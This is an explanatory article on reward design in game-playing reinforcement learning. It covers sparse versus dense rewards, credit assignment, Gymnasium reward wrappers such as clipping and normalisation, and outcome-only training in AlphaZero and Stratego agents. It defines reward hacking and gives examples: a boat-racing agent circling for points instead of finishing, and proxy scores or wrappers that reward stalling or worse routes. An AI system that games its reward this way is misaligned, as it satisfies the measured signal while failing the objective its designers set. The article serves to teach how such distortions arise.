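# Sparse and dense rewards in game-playing reinforcement learning, and how reward shaping distorts behaviour

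## How a game's reward becomes a learning signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. Researchers have long developed it on games because games take little computing power to run, can be restarted at any time and have a built-in measure of success. The agent's designers still write the code that computes the reward, using the result of the game, the points on the screen or extra terms they write themselves.

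An agent rewarded only for winning has almost nothing to learn from at first, because it hardly ever wins. Designers therefore often add smaller, more frequent rewards for things that look like progress. These can make learning much faster, but they can also teach the agent to collect the small rewards and neglect the game. Researchers have worked since at least the late 1990s on how to speed up learning without distorting the agent's behaviour.

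### The learning loop

In a very small example game, the player moves along a corridor with 20 junctions and turns left or right at each one. The correct turn leads to the next junction, and the wrong turn ends the attempt. The correct turn varies from junction to junction, and nothing on the walls shows which it is. The correct turn at junction 20 opens the exit and gives a reward of 1. All other turns give 0.

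The state is the situation the agent is in, here the number of the junction. The action is left or right. After each action, the game moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, usually a probability for each action. An untrained agent might turn left half the time at every junction. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. Training adjusts the policy over many episodes so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

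The agent's task is to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually weighted less. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the return from step t as the sum of γ^(k−t) · r(k) over all steps k from t to the end. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. A perfect run through the corridor yields nineteen zeros and then a 1, so the return from the first junction is γ^19, which is 0.83 if γ is 0.99 and 0.14 if γ is 0.9. The designer's choice of γ therefore determines how much a distant win counts at the start.

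The value of a state is the agent's expected return from that state if it follows its policy. The value of an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. For an agent that turns at random, with γ set to 1 for simplicity, junction 20 has a value of 1/2; the correct turn there has a value of 1 and the wrong turn a value of 0. Junction 1 has a value of about one millionth. Most modern methods estimate state or action values from experience and shift the policy towards actions with higher values.

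### What the designers want and what the learner receives

In the corridor, the designers want the agent to reach the exit, and the agent is rewarded for reaching it. In larger games, the reward rarely matches the designers' goal so closely. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) turned the strategy game of that name into a research environment. Two players mine resources, construct buildings and raise armies, and a player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. In this game, four things that are easy to confuse are distinct.

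The true objective is what the designers want the agent to achieve. For StarCraft, the researchers named beating top human players as a long-term goal. They scored a win, tie or loss as 1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game and called this "the real reward that we care about". But an agent can win games without meeting the objective. The game's built-in opponent follows handwritten rules, and the researchers warned that its strategies are narrow and easy to exploit. An agent could beat it every time with a trick that no good human player would fall for.

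The displayed score is separate from the reward. StarCraft II shows players a "Blizzard score" (named after the game's developer) on the final screen, and the research environment makes it available at every step. It adds up the player's current resources, researched upgrades, and units and buildings that are standing or under construction, so mining raises it and losing units lowers it. The score doesn't count anything about the opponent, so attacking the enemy base doesn't raise it in itself and may well lower it through lost units. Vinyals and colleagues noted that the score correlates with winning only "to some extent".

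The reward itself, the number the learner receives, comes last. It may be the result, the change in score since the previous step, or something the designers have computed from both. Training responds only to this number. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that when the reward was the Blizzard score, score and win rate did not always rise together, especially against easy opponents. An agent busy improving its score could miss its best opportunity to win by not attacking the enemy base. This brief observation about one agent design shows that score and winning can diverge, but not how often the difference matters.

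A proxy reward is a measurable reward that designers use in place of the true objective. The Blizzard score is one, and strictly speaking so is a win against the built-in opponent. Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, means getting high reward in a way that fails the true objective. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Ordinary training on a reward that doesn't match the true objective can cause this without any cunning on the agent's part.

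Pignatelli and colleagues cite a theorem that, under mild conditions, some reward function agrees with a designer's preferences among policies. But the theorem gives a programmer little help in writing that function, and it doesn't establish whether an agent could learn from the function in a reasonable time.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward is zero on almost every step. For example, a game might give +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end, and nothing before that. A dense reward gives informative feedback on many steps. Reward shaping adds rewards to the original one to speed up learning, and it usually makes a sparse reward denser.

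The corridor's reward is sparse. A random agent makes 20 correct choices in a row with probability (1/2)^20, or about once in 1,048,576 attempts. Until it does, every attempt returns 0, so value estimates that start at 0 stay there and give the agent no basis for choosing between turns at any junction. After a million attempts, there is still a 39 per cent chance that the agent has never reached the exit. Ten more junctions would multiply the expected number of attempts by 1,024.

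Now suppose the designers give the agent a reward of 0.05 for each correct turn. The agent can immediately tell a right turn from a wrong one at any junction. With only two choices per junction, an agent that remembers every outcome needs at most 21 attempts. In the worst case, it fails once at each junction and then completes a clean run. Real algorithms would need more attempts because they adjust their estimates gradually, but the difference between 21 and a million explains why designers find shaping so tempting.

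Research papers often mention sparse rewards, but Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) found in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* that only a handful of the studies that blame sparsity for a task's difficulty define it. They represent a game as a network of states joined by possible moves, and define its reward density as the number of moves that give more than the base reward (usually zero) divided by the number of all moves. A task has sparse rewards if its density is above 0 but far below 1. They set no threshold, and the measure serves to rank tasks against each other.

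Reward density does not rank environments by difficulty, as the same researchers showed. In a small map with 101 moves, three of which led to the goal, they blocked up to four unrewarded moves. Density rose slightly, from 3/101 to 3/97, yet an agent exploring at random for 200,000 steps reached the goal less often. The mismatch is starker in the corridor, where one of 40 possible moves is rewarded, giving a density of 0.025, close to the map's 0.03. Stretching the corridor to 30 junctions lowers the density only to 0.017 but makes random success a thousand times rarer. Learning depends on how often the agent meets a reward in play, so "sparse" here refers to the steps an agent takes, not the moves available on the map.

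The definition of a dense reward includes the word "informative" because frequency alone is not enough. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) separated the frequency of a reward from the information it provides. They used a grid game in which the agent has to find an invisible path by probing, and each step off the path sends it back to the start. One version gave a reward of 1 only for completing the path. Another gave 0.1 for forward progress. A third gave rewards as often as the second, but they were tiny and came from stepping back onto tiles the agent already knew.

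With no other aid to exploration, an agent built on a memory network called RetNet completed the path in 16 per cent of test episodes under the sparse reward, 75 per cent under the progress reward and 7 per cent under the reward for going over old ground. The three rewards ranked in the same order for the other four memory networks, with ten training runs for each combination of network and reward. Finishing always had a higher return than collecting the small rewards. At the discount factor of 0.995 used in the experiments, an agent that collected a small reward on every step for ever would have a return of about 0.16, against 1 for reaching the end. A dense reward can therefore do harm even when it leaves the best policy unchanged, by making agents less likely to find that policy, as the reward for going over old ground did here.

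### Credit assignment

If the agent stumbles on the exit, it receives a single reward of 1 after 20 turns. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which earlier actions contributed to a late reward. In the corridor, simply crediting all 20 turns works because every one was necessary.

That answer fails in most games. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a task in which the agent makes a series of two-way choices and only the first determines whether the episode ends with a reward of 1 or 0. After a successful episode, a learner that credits every action equally will also strengthen the later choices, which had no effect. Action values can distinguish the choice that mattered from the rest. If the agent chooses at random, the starting state has a value of 1/2, the good first action has a value of 1 and the bad one has a value of 0. At every later state, the two actions have the same value.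 The advantage, which is an action's value minus the state's value, is therefore +1/2 or −1/2 for the first choice and zero for all the others. But the agent has to estimate these values from experience, and it needs enough episodes, with enough variation in the choices, for the irrelevant actions to average out.

Many algorithms update their value estimates during the episode, moving the estimated value of a state towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. In its basic one-step form, this method spreads credit backwards slowly. After the first success in the corridor, only the correct turn at junction 20 gains value. The correct turn at junction 19 gains value when the agent next reaches junction 20, which by luck alone happens about once in 524,288 attempts. The process then has to repeat for each earlier junction.

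In StarCraft, the agents of Vinyals and colleagues acted about 180 times a minute, so a 20-minute game contains some 3,600 decisions and ends in one result. An early choice of building may decide the outcome, but its effects can remain unclear until the armies fight.

Even a short delay between an action and its reward measurably impairs learning. Molinghen and Lenaerts trained a team of agents in a grid game where each agent can block laser beams of its own colour so that the others can cross. They used potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing the best policy, to reward each agent the first time it crossed each laser. They gave this reward either immediately or one to four steps late. Rewards were equally dense in every condition, but across 30 training runs the agents learned better policies the shorter the delay was. The game is small and the test used a single learning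 algorithm, but the result fits the theory that an added reward helps partly because it arrives soon after the action it rewards.

### Five views on reward design

With sparse rewards, the agent has to reach a reward, and the learning algorithm has to determine which actions led to it. There are five main views on how to solve these two problems.

1. Reward only the result, because every added term is a chance to teach the agent something other than winning.
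2. Design dense rewards by hand, because in long games an agent may never reach the result without guidance, and designers can correct side effects as they appear.
3. Add rewards only in potential-based form, which keeps the best policy what it was.
4. Leave the task's reward alone and improve exploration, so that the agent finds rare rewards by seeking out unfamiliar situations.
5. Learn the reward from people's behaviour or judgements, or have a language model write it, because designers are poor at putting what they want into numbers.

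Supporters of these views disagree about how much shaping improves on a sparse reward for the same task, and whether the improvement lasts to the end of training or only speeds up the early stage. They also disagree about whether the distortion comes from the added reward terms, the game's own score, or a learner that settles for the first behaviour that yields reward. Finally, they disagree about whether designers can count on testing to catch distorted behaviour before they rely on the agent.

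## What reward wrappers change

A layer of code called a reward wrapper often changes the game's reward before it reaches the learner. Most wrappers are used because learning algorithms cope badly with rewards that are very large, very small or very uneven, and few researchers would call this designing a reward. But some wrappers change which policy has the highest return, so an agent's behaviour can go wrong even when the game's own reward was sound and nobody has added a shaping term.

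### How a wrapper works

Gymnasium is a Python library that gives games and other tasks a common interface. The learner calls step() with an action and gets back five values: an observation of the new state, the reward, two flags that mark the end of an episode, and a collection of extra information called info. The flag "terminated" means the task itself has ended, for example because the player has won or died. The flag "truncated" means something outside the task, usually a time limit, has cut the episode short.

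A wrapper contains a game and offers the same functions as the game. When the learner calls the wrapper's step(), the wrapper calls the game's step() and changes the result on its way back. Gymnasium's *Reward Wrappers* describes a base class, RewardWrapper, for changing the reward alone. The programmer writes one method, reward(), which takes the old number and returns the new one. In the source code, which the documentation of Minigrid (a set of small grid games) reproduces, the other four values pass through untouched. A wrapper that cuts every reward to the range from −1 to 1 needs only three lines:

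```python
class Clip(gym.RewardWrapper):
    def reward(self, r):
        return max(-1.0, min(1.0, r))
```

A wrapped game has the same interface as an unwrapped one, so programmers can nest wrappers, and the learner gets no sign that the reward has changed. The reward() method receives only the reward value, not the state. A potential-based term depends on the state, so programmers who want to add one have to override step() instead.

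### Clipping

Clipping limits every reward to a fixed range, and Gymnasium's ClipReward wrapper does this with a lower and an upper bound. Suppose one route through a level gives 100 points once and another gives 1 point three times. After clipping to the range from −1 to 1, the first route is worth 1 and the second is still worth 3, so an agent that maximises the clipped return takes the worse route. Clipping to this range changes nothing in a game such as Pong, where every reward already lies between −1 and 1.

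The practice became standard through the deep Q-network (DQN), described in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained DQN to play a varied set of Atari games, and its reward at each step was the change in score, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), they clipped rewards so that they could use the same settings, such as the learning rate, for every game, and to make the numerical optimisation easier. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) reports high scores ranging from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Without clipping, a learning rate that suits one of these games would work badly for the other, because the size of each update to the network depends on the size of the error it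 corrects.

In exchange, clipping hides the size of rewards from the agent, which can't tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen et al., 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where the reward is the number of pins knocked down. Clipping makes every policy that knocks down at least one pin optimal.

### Evidence that clipping changed play

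In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) tested whether any of this matters in real games. They trained Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on 57 Atari games in three forms: with clipping, without clipping, and without clipping but with their own method, Pop-Art, which rescales the quantities the network learns to predict and leaves the rewards unchanged.

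In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, far more than eating a pellet. The clipped agent pursued ghosts no more than pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, a shooting game, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more points in the long run. The researchers attributed the Pop-Art agent's lower score partly to the discount factor of 0.99, under which both agents considered only rewards in the next dozen or so seconds.

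Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, and across all 57 the median gain was 0.4 per cent and the mean gain 34 per cent. Results varied widely, with much better scores on Gopher and Centipede and much worse ones on Video Pinball and Star Gunner. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of reward clipping, because the unclipped agents also did without DQN's clipping of the learning errors. But the Ms. Pac-Man result is what one would expect of an agent that can distinguish the reward for a ghost from the reward for a pellet.

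Clipping did better in later experiments. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) trained a different type of agent on the same 57 games, with eight training runs per game. Agents that learned from raw rewards did very badly. Clipping did significantly better than Pop-Art overall, although the clipped agent got stuck in poor policies on several games, including Centipede. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 games at once. With Pop-Art, the agent's median score was 110 per cent of the human level with clipped rewards and 101 per cent with unclipped rewards. Without Pop-Art, it was barely 60 per cent with clipped rewards and close to zero with unclipped rewards. Clipping and Pop-Art can therefore work together, and clipping alone had not solved the problem of scale.

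Hessel and colleagues suggested that clipping, besides limiting the scale of rewards, gives the agent a useful proxy goal. When nearly every reward is larger than 1, maximising the clipped return amounts to scoring as often as possible, and in many Atari games an agent that scores often also scores highly. If so, clipping's success on Atari is weak evidence that it will suit another game. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues took a similar view in *Return-based Scaling* (2021). They found that clipping worked well overall but made Bowling and Skiing impossible to solve.

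### What agents use instead

Pop-Art works inside the learner, where it keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values the network should predict. The network's last layer, with inputs h, weights w and constant b, outputs a normalised value n = w·h + b. The real value estimate is σn + μ. When new experience changes μ and σ to μ′ and σ′, every value estimate would otherwise jump, including those that were already right, so the algorithm simultaneously replaces w with wσ/σ′ and b with (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′. The new output σ′n′ + μ′ then equals the old one exactly. A route worth 100 remains worth more than a route worth 3, whatever the current scale.

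Pohlen and colleagues chose to compress the values instead. Their agent learns h(Q), where Q is the value of an action and

h(z) = sign(z) · (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

with a small constant ε. Leaving out the ε term, h turns 100 into about 9 and 3 into 1, so the better route still wins but the numbers lie closer together. At each update, the learner undoes the compression of the next state's value, adds the reward, and compresses the sum again. This does not preserve every preference when outcomes depend on chance. A one-in-ten chance of 100 points is worth 10 on average, twice as much as a certain 5. In compressed form, the gamble averages about 0.9 and the certain 5 becomes about 1.4, so the agent takes the 5.

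Dann and Thangarajah (2021) reported in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* that compression had become the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari. Agent57, then the leading Atari agent, used it. Schaul and colleagues proposed a third method, which divides each learning error by a scale computed from all the rewards and returns the agent has met so far. They had seen Pop-Art fail on Asterix, where the six-digit score counter resets to zero at a million, giving the agent a reward of −1,000,000 in a single step. Pop-Art's estimates, which follow recent data closely, jumped at each reset, and the agent's play repeatedly collapsed.

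Many researchers still clip rewards. The Atari experiments in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduce each training reward to its sign (−1, 0 or 1). Those in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) do the same when storing rewards for later training, but leave them unchanged during play. For whole-number scores, taking the sign is equivalent to clipping to the range from −1 to 1, but a reward of 0.5 would become 1 instead of staying 0.5.

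### Scaling and shifting

TransformReward, another Gymnasium wrapper, passes each reward through any function the programmer supplies. The example in an older version of Gymnasium's documentation multiplies each reward by 0.01. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number too, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Changing the scale of rewards can stop an agent from learning. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), a standard algorithm called A2C scored 0.99 on the small game Catch, but only 0.002 when all rewards were multiplied by 1,000. A2C with Pop-Art scored 0.996 at that larger scale. Neither version learned the game when rewards were a thousandth of their normal size, so Pop-Art helped only with the larger rewards. Each condition had 12 training runs.

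The current documentation uses 2r + 1 as its example. Doubling the reward doesn't change which policy is best, but adding 1 gives the agent an extra reward of 1 for every step it spends in the game. Ignoring discounting, an episode that lasts T steps and earns a total of R now returns 2R + T. The best policy stays the same if every episode has the same length, but may change if a policy can affect the length. For example, suppose an agent can win a game in 5 steps for a total reward of 10, or stall for 50 steps and earn nothing. After the transformation, winning returns 2 × 10 + 5 = 25 and stalling returns 50.

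Discounting reduces the effect but may not remove it. At γ = 0.99, with the reward of 10 given on the fifth step, winning is worth about 24 and stalling about 40. At γ = 0.9, winning is worth about 17 and stalling about 10, so winning is the better choice. A negative shift instead penalises each extra step, so an agent that cannot yet win may learn to lose quickly. The documentation applies its example to CartPole, a pole-balancing task that gives a reward of 1 for every step, so 2r + 1 triples the reward. The same line, copied into a game that rewards winning, can make stalling worth more than winning.

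Shifts also make learning harder even when they don't change the best policy, because the agent must estimate how many steps remain before it can estimate a state's value. Schaul and colleagues examined Skiing, which gives a large negative reward on every step. A network whose value estimates start near zero, as is usual, could take 500 million frames to get the average value right. When they set the starting value to match early returns, the agent improved sooner and passed the human level after 2 billion frames. They ran each setting three times and called the experiment preliminary.

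### Normalising

NormalizeReward chooses the scale automatically. The source code published by Gymnasium keeps a running sum G of past rewards and updates it at every step t:

G(t) = γ · G(t−1) · (1 − d(t)) + r(t)

Here d(t) is 1 if the step terminates the episode and 0 otherwise. The wrapper then passes on

r′(t) = r(t) / √(Var(G) + ε)

where Var(G) is the variance of all the values G has taken so far and ε, by default 0.00000001, prevents division by zero. The default γ is 0.99. G looks backwards, whereas the return adds up future rewards, and a comment in the code admits that using it "makes no sense" except for compatibility with older versions.

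The wrapper doesn't subtract the mean reward. Neither does the version in lagom, another reinforcement learning library, whose developers say that subtraction would alter the shape of the reward and might make the agent worse. Subtracting a mean shifts the rewards, so in games of varying length it would cause the same problem as 2r + 1.

The scale drifts during training because the variance depends on what the agent has done. Suppose an agent has played a million steps without any reward and then wins, for a reward of 1. The variance of G rises from almost zero to about a millionth. The reward is divided by the square root of that, a thousandth, so the learner receives about 1,000. As wins become common, the variance grows and the learner receives less for each win. In the corridor with 20 junctions, once an unbroken series of perfect runs makes up a tenth of all the agent's steps so far,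 the learner receives a little under 4 for reaching the exit, although the game's own reward is still 1.

The wrapper divides all rewards by the same number at any one moment, so it hardly changes the ranking of policies. But when that number changes, the value estimates the agent learned at the old scale become wrong. Pop-Art corrects the network's last layer whenever the scale changes, but a wrapper cannot do this because it has no access to the network. Gymnasium's developers warn that the scaling will be incorrect if the wrapper is newly created or the policy has changed recently. They also provide a setting that freezes the statistics for testing a trained agent.

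Such code is easy to overlook in published results. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) examined the standard implementation of PPO, a popular algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. The implementation scaled rewards by a running statistic of this kind and clipped them, usually to between −5 and 5 or −10 and 10, but PPO's own paper barely described these details or left them out. Engstrom and colleagues found that many of the implementation's undocumented details were needed to reach PPO's reported performance.

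### The order of wrappers

When a programmer stacks several wrappers, the one closest to the game acts first. Suppose that the game pays 5:

```python
env = ClipReward(env, -1, 1)                  # 5 becomes 1
env = TransformReward(env, lambda r: 10 * r)  # 1 becomes 10
```

The order of clipping and multiplication changes the relative size of rewards as well as their scale. If rewards are clipped at 1 and then multiplied by 10, a reward of 5 becomes 10 and a reward of 0.05 becomes 0.5, a twentieth as much. If they are multiplied first, the 5 becomes 50 and is then clipped to 1, while the 0.05 still becomes 0.5, which is now half as much.

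With a limit of 10, clipping after normalisation would cut the first win in the example above from 1,000 to 10. Clipping before normalisation would leave it at 1,000, because the game's reward of 1 is already within the limit. The order also matters when a designer adds potential-based terms, since clipping their sum with the game's reward can void the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly does not claim this guarantee for its clipped reward, even though the limit affected only 0.4 to 5.2 per cent of turns in its three test domains.

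### Ending the episode at each lost life

Many Atari games give the player several lives. A common wrapper sets "terminated" to true whenever the player loses one, even though the game continues. Hessel and colleagues called this heuristic quite specific to Atari and left it out of their experiments. Much current work still uses the wrapper, including both of the 2026 studies that reduce rewards to their sign.

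The wrapper changes the return without changing any individual reward. When losing a life ends the episode, the learner has no next state whose value it can add to the reward, so the return excludes any points the agent might earn with its remaining lives. In games where dying doesn't reduce the score, this gives the learner a much earlier sign that dying is bad.

If every life begins under the same conditions and γ is 1, the policy that scores the most per life also scores the most per game, and the wrapper does no harm. When dying has an advantage, though, the wrapper can reverse the agent's preference. For example, a player near the time limit might be in a corner with only 20 points left to collect, when losing a life would return it to the start with time to collect 100. Dying is worth 100 in the real game and staying is worth 20, but the wrapper makes dying worth 0, so the agent stays.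 Its score will be lower, but some designers would welcome this behaviour because they don't want an agent that dies on purpose.

### Logging the original return

The learner's reward is a poor measure of how well the agent plays. In the example with two routes, an agent that switches from the 100-point route to the 3-point route raises its clipped return from 1 to 3, so a training curve drawn from clipped rewards would show improvement while the score fell by 97 per cent. With NormalizeReward, the curve can stay flat while the score rises, because the divisor rises too.

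The remedy is to record the reward before any other wrapper changes it. MO-Gymnasium, a related library for tasks with several rewards at once, has a wrapper that adds up each episode's rewards and puts the total in info, together with the episode's length and duration. Such a wrapper records the true score if it is placed directly around the game, whatever the outer wrappers do. If it is placed outside the wrapper that ends episodes at each lost life, it logs the score of a single life as if it were a whole game. In the Atari experiments in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), the agent learns from clipped rewards, but all the reported scores are raw game scores.

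## The case for rewarding only the result

The simplest reward depends only on the result of the game. Supporters argue that a reward should define what the agent has to achieve and leave the agent to find out how.

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), uses chess to illustrate the argument. According to *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, a reader's notes on their discussion, a win should be worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. An agent rewarded for a sub-goal such as capturing pawns may pursue captures even when doing so loses the game.

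Suppose the designers add 0.2 for each captured piece. Without discounting, an agent that checkmates its opponent after two captures has a return of 1.4. An agent that takes 13 pieces and then loses to the remaining three has a return of 1.6. At 0.01 per capture, no loss can outscore a win, but the bonus still affects close decisions. A win is worth 2 more than a loss, so the agent would give up almost half a percentage point of its chance of winning for one more capture.

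Supporters add that an agent can learn the value of sub-goals from results. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) mentions earlier work by Beal and Smith, who started with random values for the pieces in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and improved them using only games a program played against itself. A piece value learned this way is a prediction about winning that later games can correct, whereas a capture bonus in the reward stays the same even if it makes the agent lose games.

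*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) went much further and proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel, for example, needs a wide variety of abilities to maximise its food. But even if the hypothesis is right, an agent may not be able to learns those abilities in a reasonable time from a reward that comes only at the end.

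### How one number guides every move

Backgammon provided early evidence that a program can learn some games from the result alone. Tesauro (1995) described TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself and learning from the outcome. It greatly surpassed all earlier backgammon programs. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero later reached superhuman strength in Go, and its AlphaZero did so in Go, chess and shogi. Both started from random play and were given only the rules.

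AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which predicts the result for the player about to move. The program plays both sides, and when a game ends, the rules determine the result z: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Every position in the game becomes a training example labelled with that result. AlphaGo Zero worked in much the same way, but it estimated the probability of winning, on the assumption that every game ends in a win or a loss.

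Training reduces the squared error (z − v)² between the game's result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the network's prediction v. If players win 70 per cent of games from a certain kind of position and lose the rest, the average error is smallest at v = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The network therefore learns to predict the result from positions in the middle of the game.

To choose a move, AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations. In training, it ran 800 simulations per search. Each simulation favours moves with a high probability and a high average value, and moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree searched so far, the network estimates the value of the position, or the rules determine its value if the game has ended. The search then updates the average value of each move that led to that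 position.

Moves that keep leading to good positions attract more simulations. If 600 of the 800 go through one knight move, the search gives that move a probability π of 0.75, even if the network's first guess was 0.3. Training moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search. The full quantity that training minimises is

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The second term is smallest when p matches π, and the third keeps the network's parameters θ small.

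The result thus corrects the value estimates, the value estimates guide the search, and the search gives the policy a target for every move. The policy therefore gets frequent guidance even though the only reward comes at the end of the game. The labels are crude, because a winner's blunders are labelled 1 just like its best moves. But AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, so such errors could average out.

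In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. Stockfish evaluated positions using handwritten features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, the kind of sub-goals a designer might put into a dense reward. The programs ran on different hardware, so the results aren't a clean comparison of learned and handwritten knowledge, but they show that an agent can reach this level without any reward for sub-goals.

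Silver and colleagues also did not have to redesign the reward for each game. They used the same algorithm and almost the same settings for all three, but trained a separate network for each. A network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

### Learning with hidden pieces

Chess and Go players see the whole board. In Stratego, a board game with 40 pieces a side, players see where the opponent's pieces stand but not what they are. They arrange their own pieces in secret and try to capture the opponent's flag. Games often last hundreds of moves, so the starting arrangement may affect the result long afterwards.

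*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepNash, an agent that learned the game by self-play and without search. In one game, DeepNash had lost two high-ranking pieces but estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent. Many of the opponent's best pieces had been revealed, while its own were still hidden, and it went on to win. In another game, it could have captured a 6 with its 9 but did not, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. A reward for captures would have penalised the first position and encouraged the capture in the second.

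Hidden information makes self-play less stable. As in rock, paper, scissors, a strategy that beats the current one may lose to an older one, so an agent that keeps adapting to its latest self can go round in circles. DeepNash instead aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. To get there, its algorithm subtracts the following term from the player's reward for each action:

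η · log(π / π_reg)

Here π is the action's probability under the current policy, π_reg is its probability under a reference policy, and η is 0.2. Taking an action that is twice as likely under the current policy as under the reference lowers the player's reward by 0.14 and raises the opponent's by the same amount. The algorithm periodically replaces the reference with the newly learned policy. In the idealised form of the method, these successive policies provably converge to an equilibrium of the original game. DeepNash therefore does not reward only the result, although the added term contains no advice about how to play Stratego.

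Ataraxos, a later Stratego agent, is a purer example of rewarding only the result. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, put the stabilising terms into the networks' training losses and left the reward unchanged. One network learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them, both from the outcomes of games. During play, Ataraxos also searches, using a third network to guess the hidden pieces.

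Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Only Niemeijer could adapt to his opponent over the 20 games. The evidence for DeepNash is weaker. It won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon, but Sokota and colleagues argue that most strong players had left the site by then. In a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, with losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met. The two programs have never played each other, because DeepNash's code no longer works.

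### Why self-play makes the result informative

An agent learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts, so its results have to vary. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the agent wins a share w of its games and loses the rest, the variance of its result is 4w(1 − w). The variance is highest, at 1, when the agent wins half its games, and falls to 0.04 when it wins 1 per cent. A beginner that only plays an expert loses every game, so its value estimates settle at −1 and no move looks better than any other.

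If there are no draws, an agent playing against a copy of itself wins about half its games however badly it plays, so it sees both wins and losses from the start. As the agent improves, its opponent improves too, so its share of wins stays near one half.

To beat a copy of itself, a random agent only has to outplay an equally poor player. The corridor with 20 junctions has no opponent, so the agent must make 20 correct turns to leave it, and a second copy would fail just as often.

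An agent that only plays itself may settle into a narrow way of playing. *Learning to Play Chess* describes KnightCap, a program that trained on internet chess servers to avoid the "premature convergence" of self-play. Its rating rose from 1650 to 2150 in three days and 308 games, but its programmers had given it the values of the pieces at the outset. Later programs avoided narrow play while training only against themselves. AlphaZero adds random noise to its search to keep it trying new moves, and Ataraxos's training losses keep its policy varied in the early stages.

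### Easier starting positions

When an untrained agent almost never succeeds, designers can keep the reward the same and use a curriculum, a series of tasks that gets harder as the agent improves. In the corridor, the agent could start at junction 20, where half of all random attempts succeed. Once it has learned that turn, it starts at junction 19, then at 18, and so on. An agent that remembers every outcome needs at most two attempts per stage, or 40 in all, instead of about a million.

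Some two-player games also need a curriculum, because untrained players rarely finish them. In the strategy game Generals.io, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) started training with the two players' bases 2 to 6 cells apart and widened the gap in stages to 17 to 28 cells. The reward for winning and losing stayed the same throughout.

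A curriculum changes which situations the agent meets, but not the reward it gets in them. It might leave the agent with bad habits, such as rushing at the enemy base when the base is no longer close. But such habits lose matches in the full game, so further training tends to correct them, whereas a habit that earns a shaping reward can keep being reinforced until training ends.

To build a curriculum, designers must be able to start the game from positions they choose and know which positions are easy. In the corridor, that means knowing which junctions are near the exit. In a large game, working this out may take as much expertise as writing a dense reward.

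### The cost of training

The main practical objection is that learning from results alone takes an enormous amount of play. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate its training games. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games, and that this would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

Supporters can reply that better algorithms and faster code reduce the cost. Ataraxos trained on about 160 million games for less than $8,000. But this was practical only because its simulator computes millions of moves per second. At one move per second, its 208 billion steps of play would take about 6,600 years. A designer whose game runs slowly can't train an agent this way. The comparison also involves two different learning algorithms, so we can't tell from it how much a shaped reward would have saved either of them.

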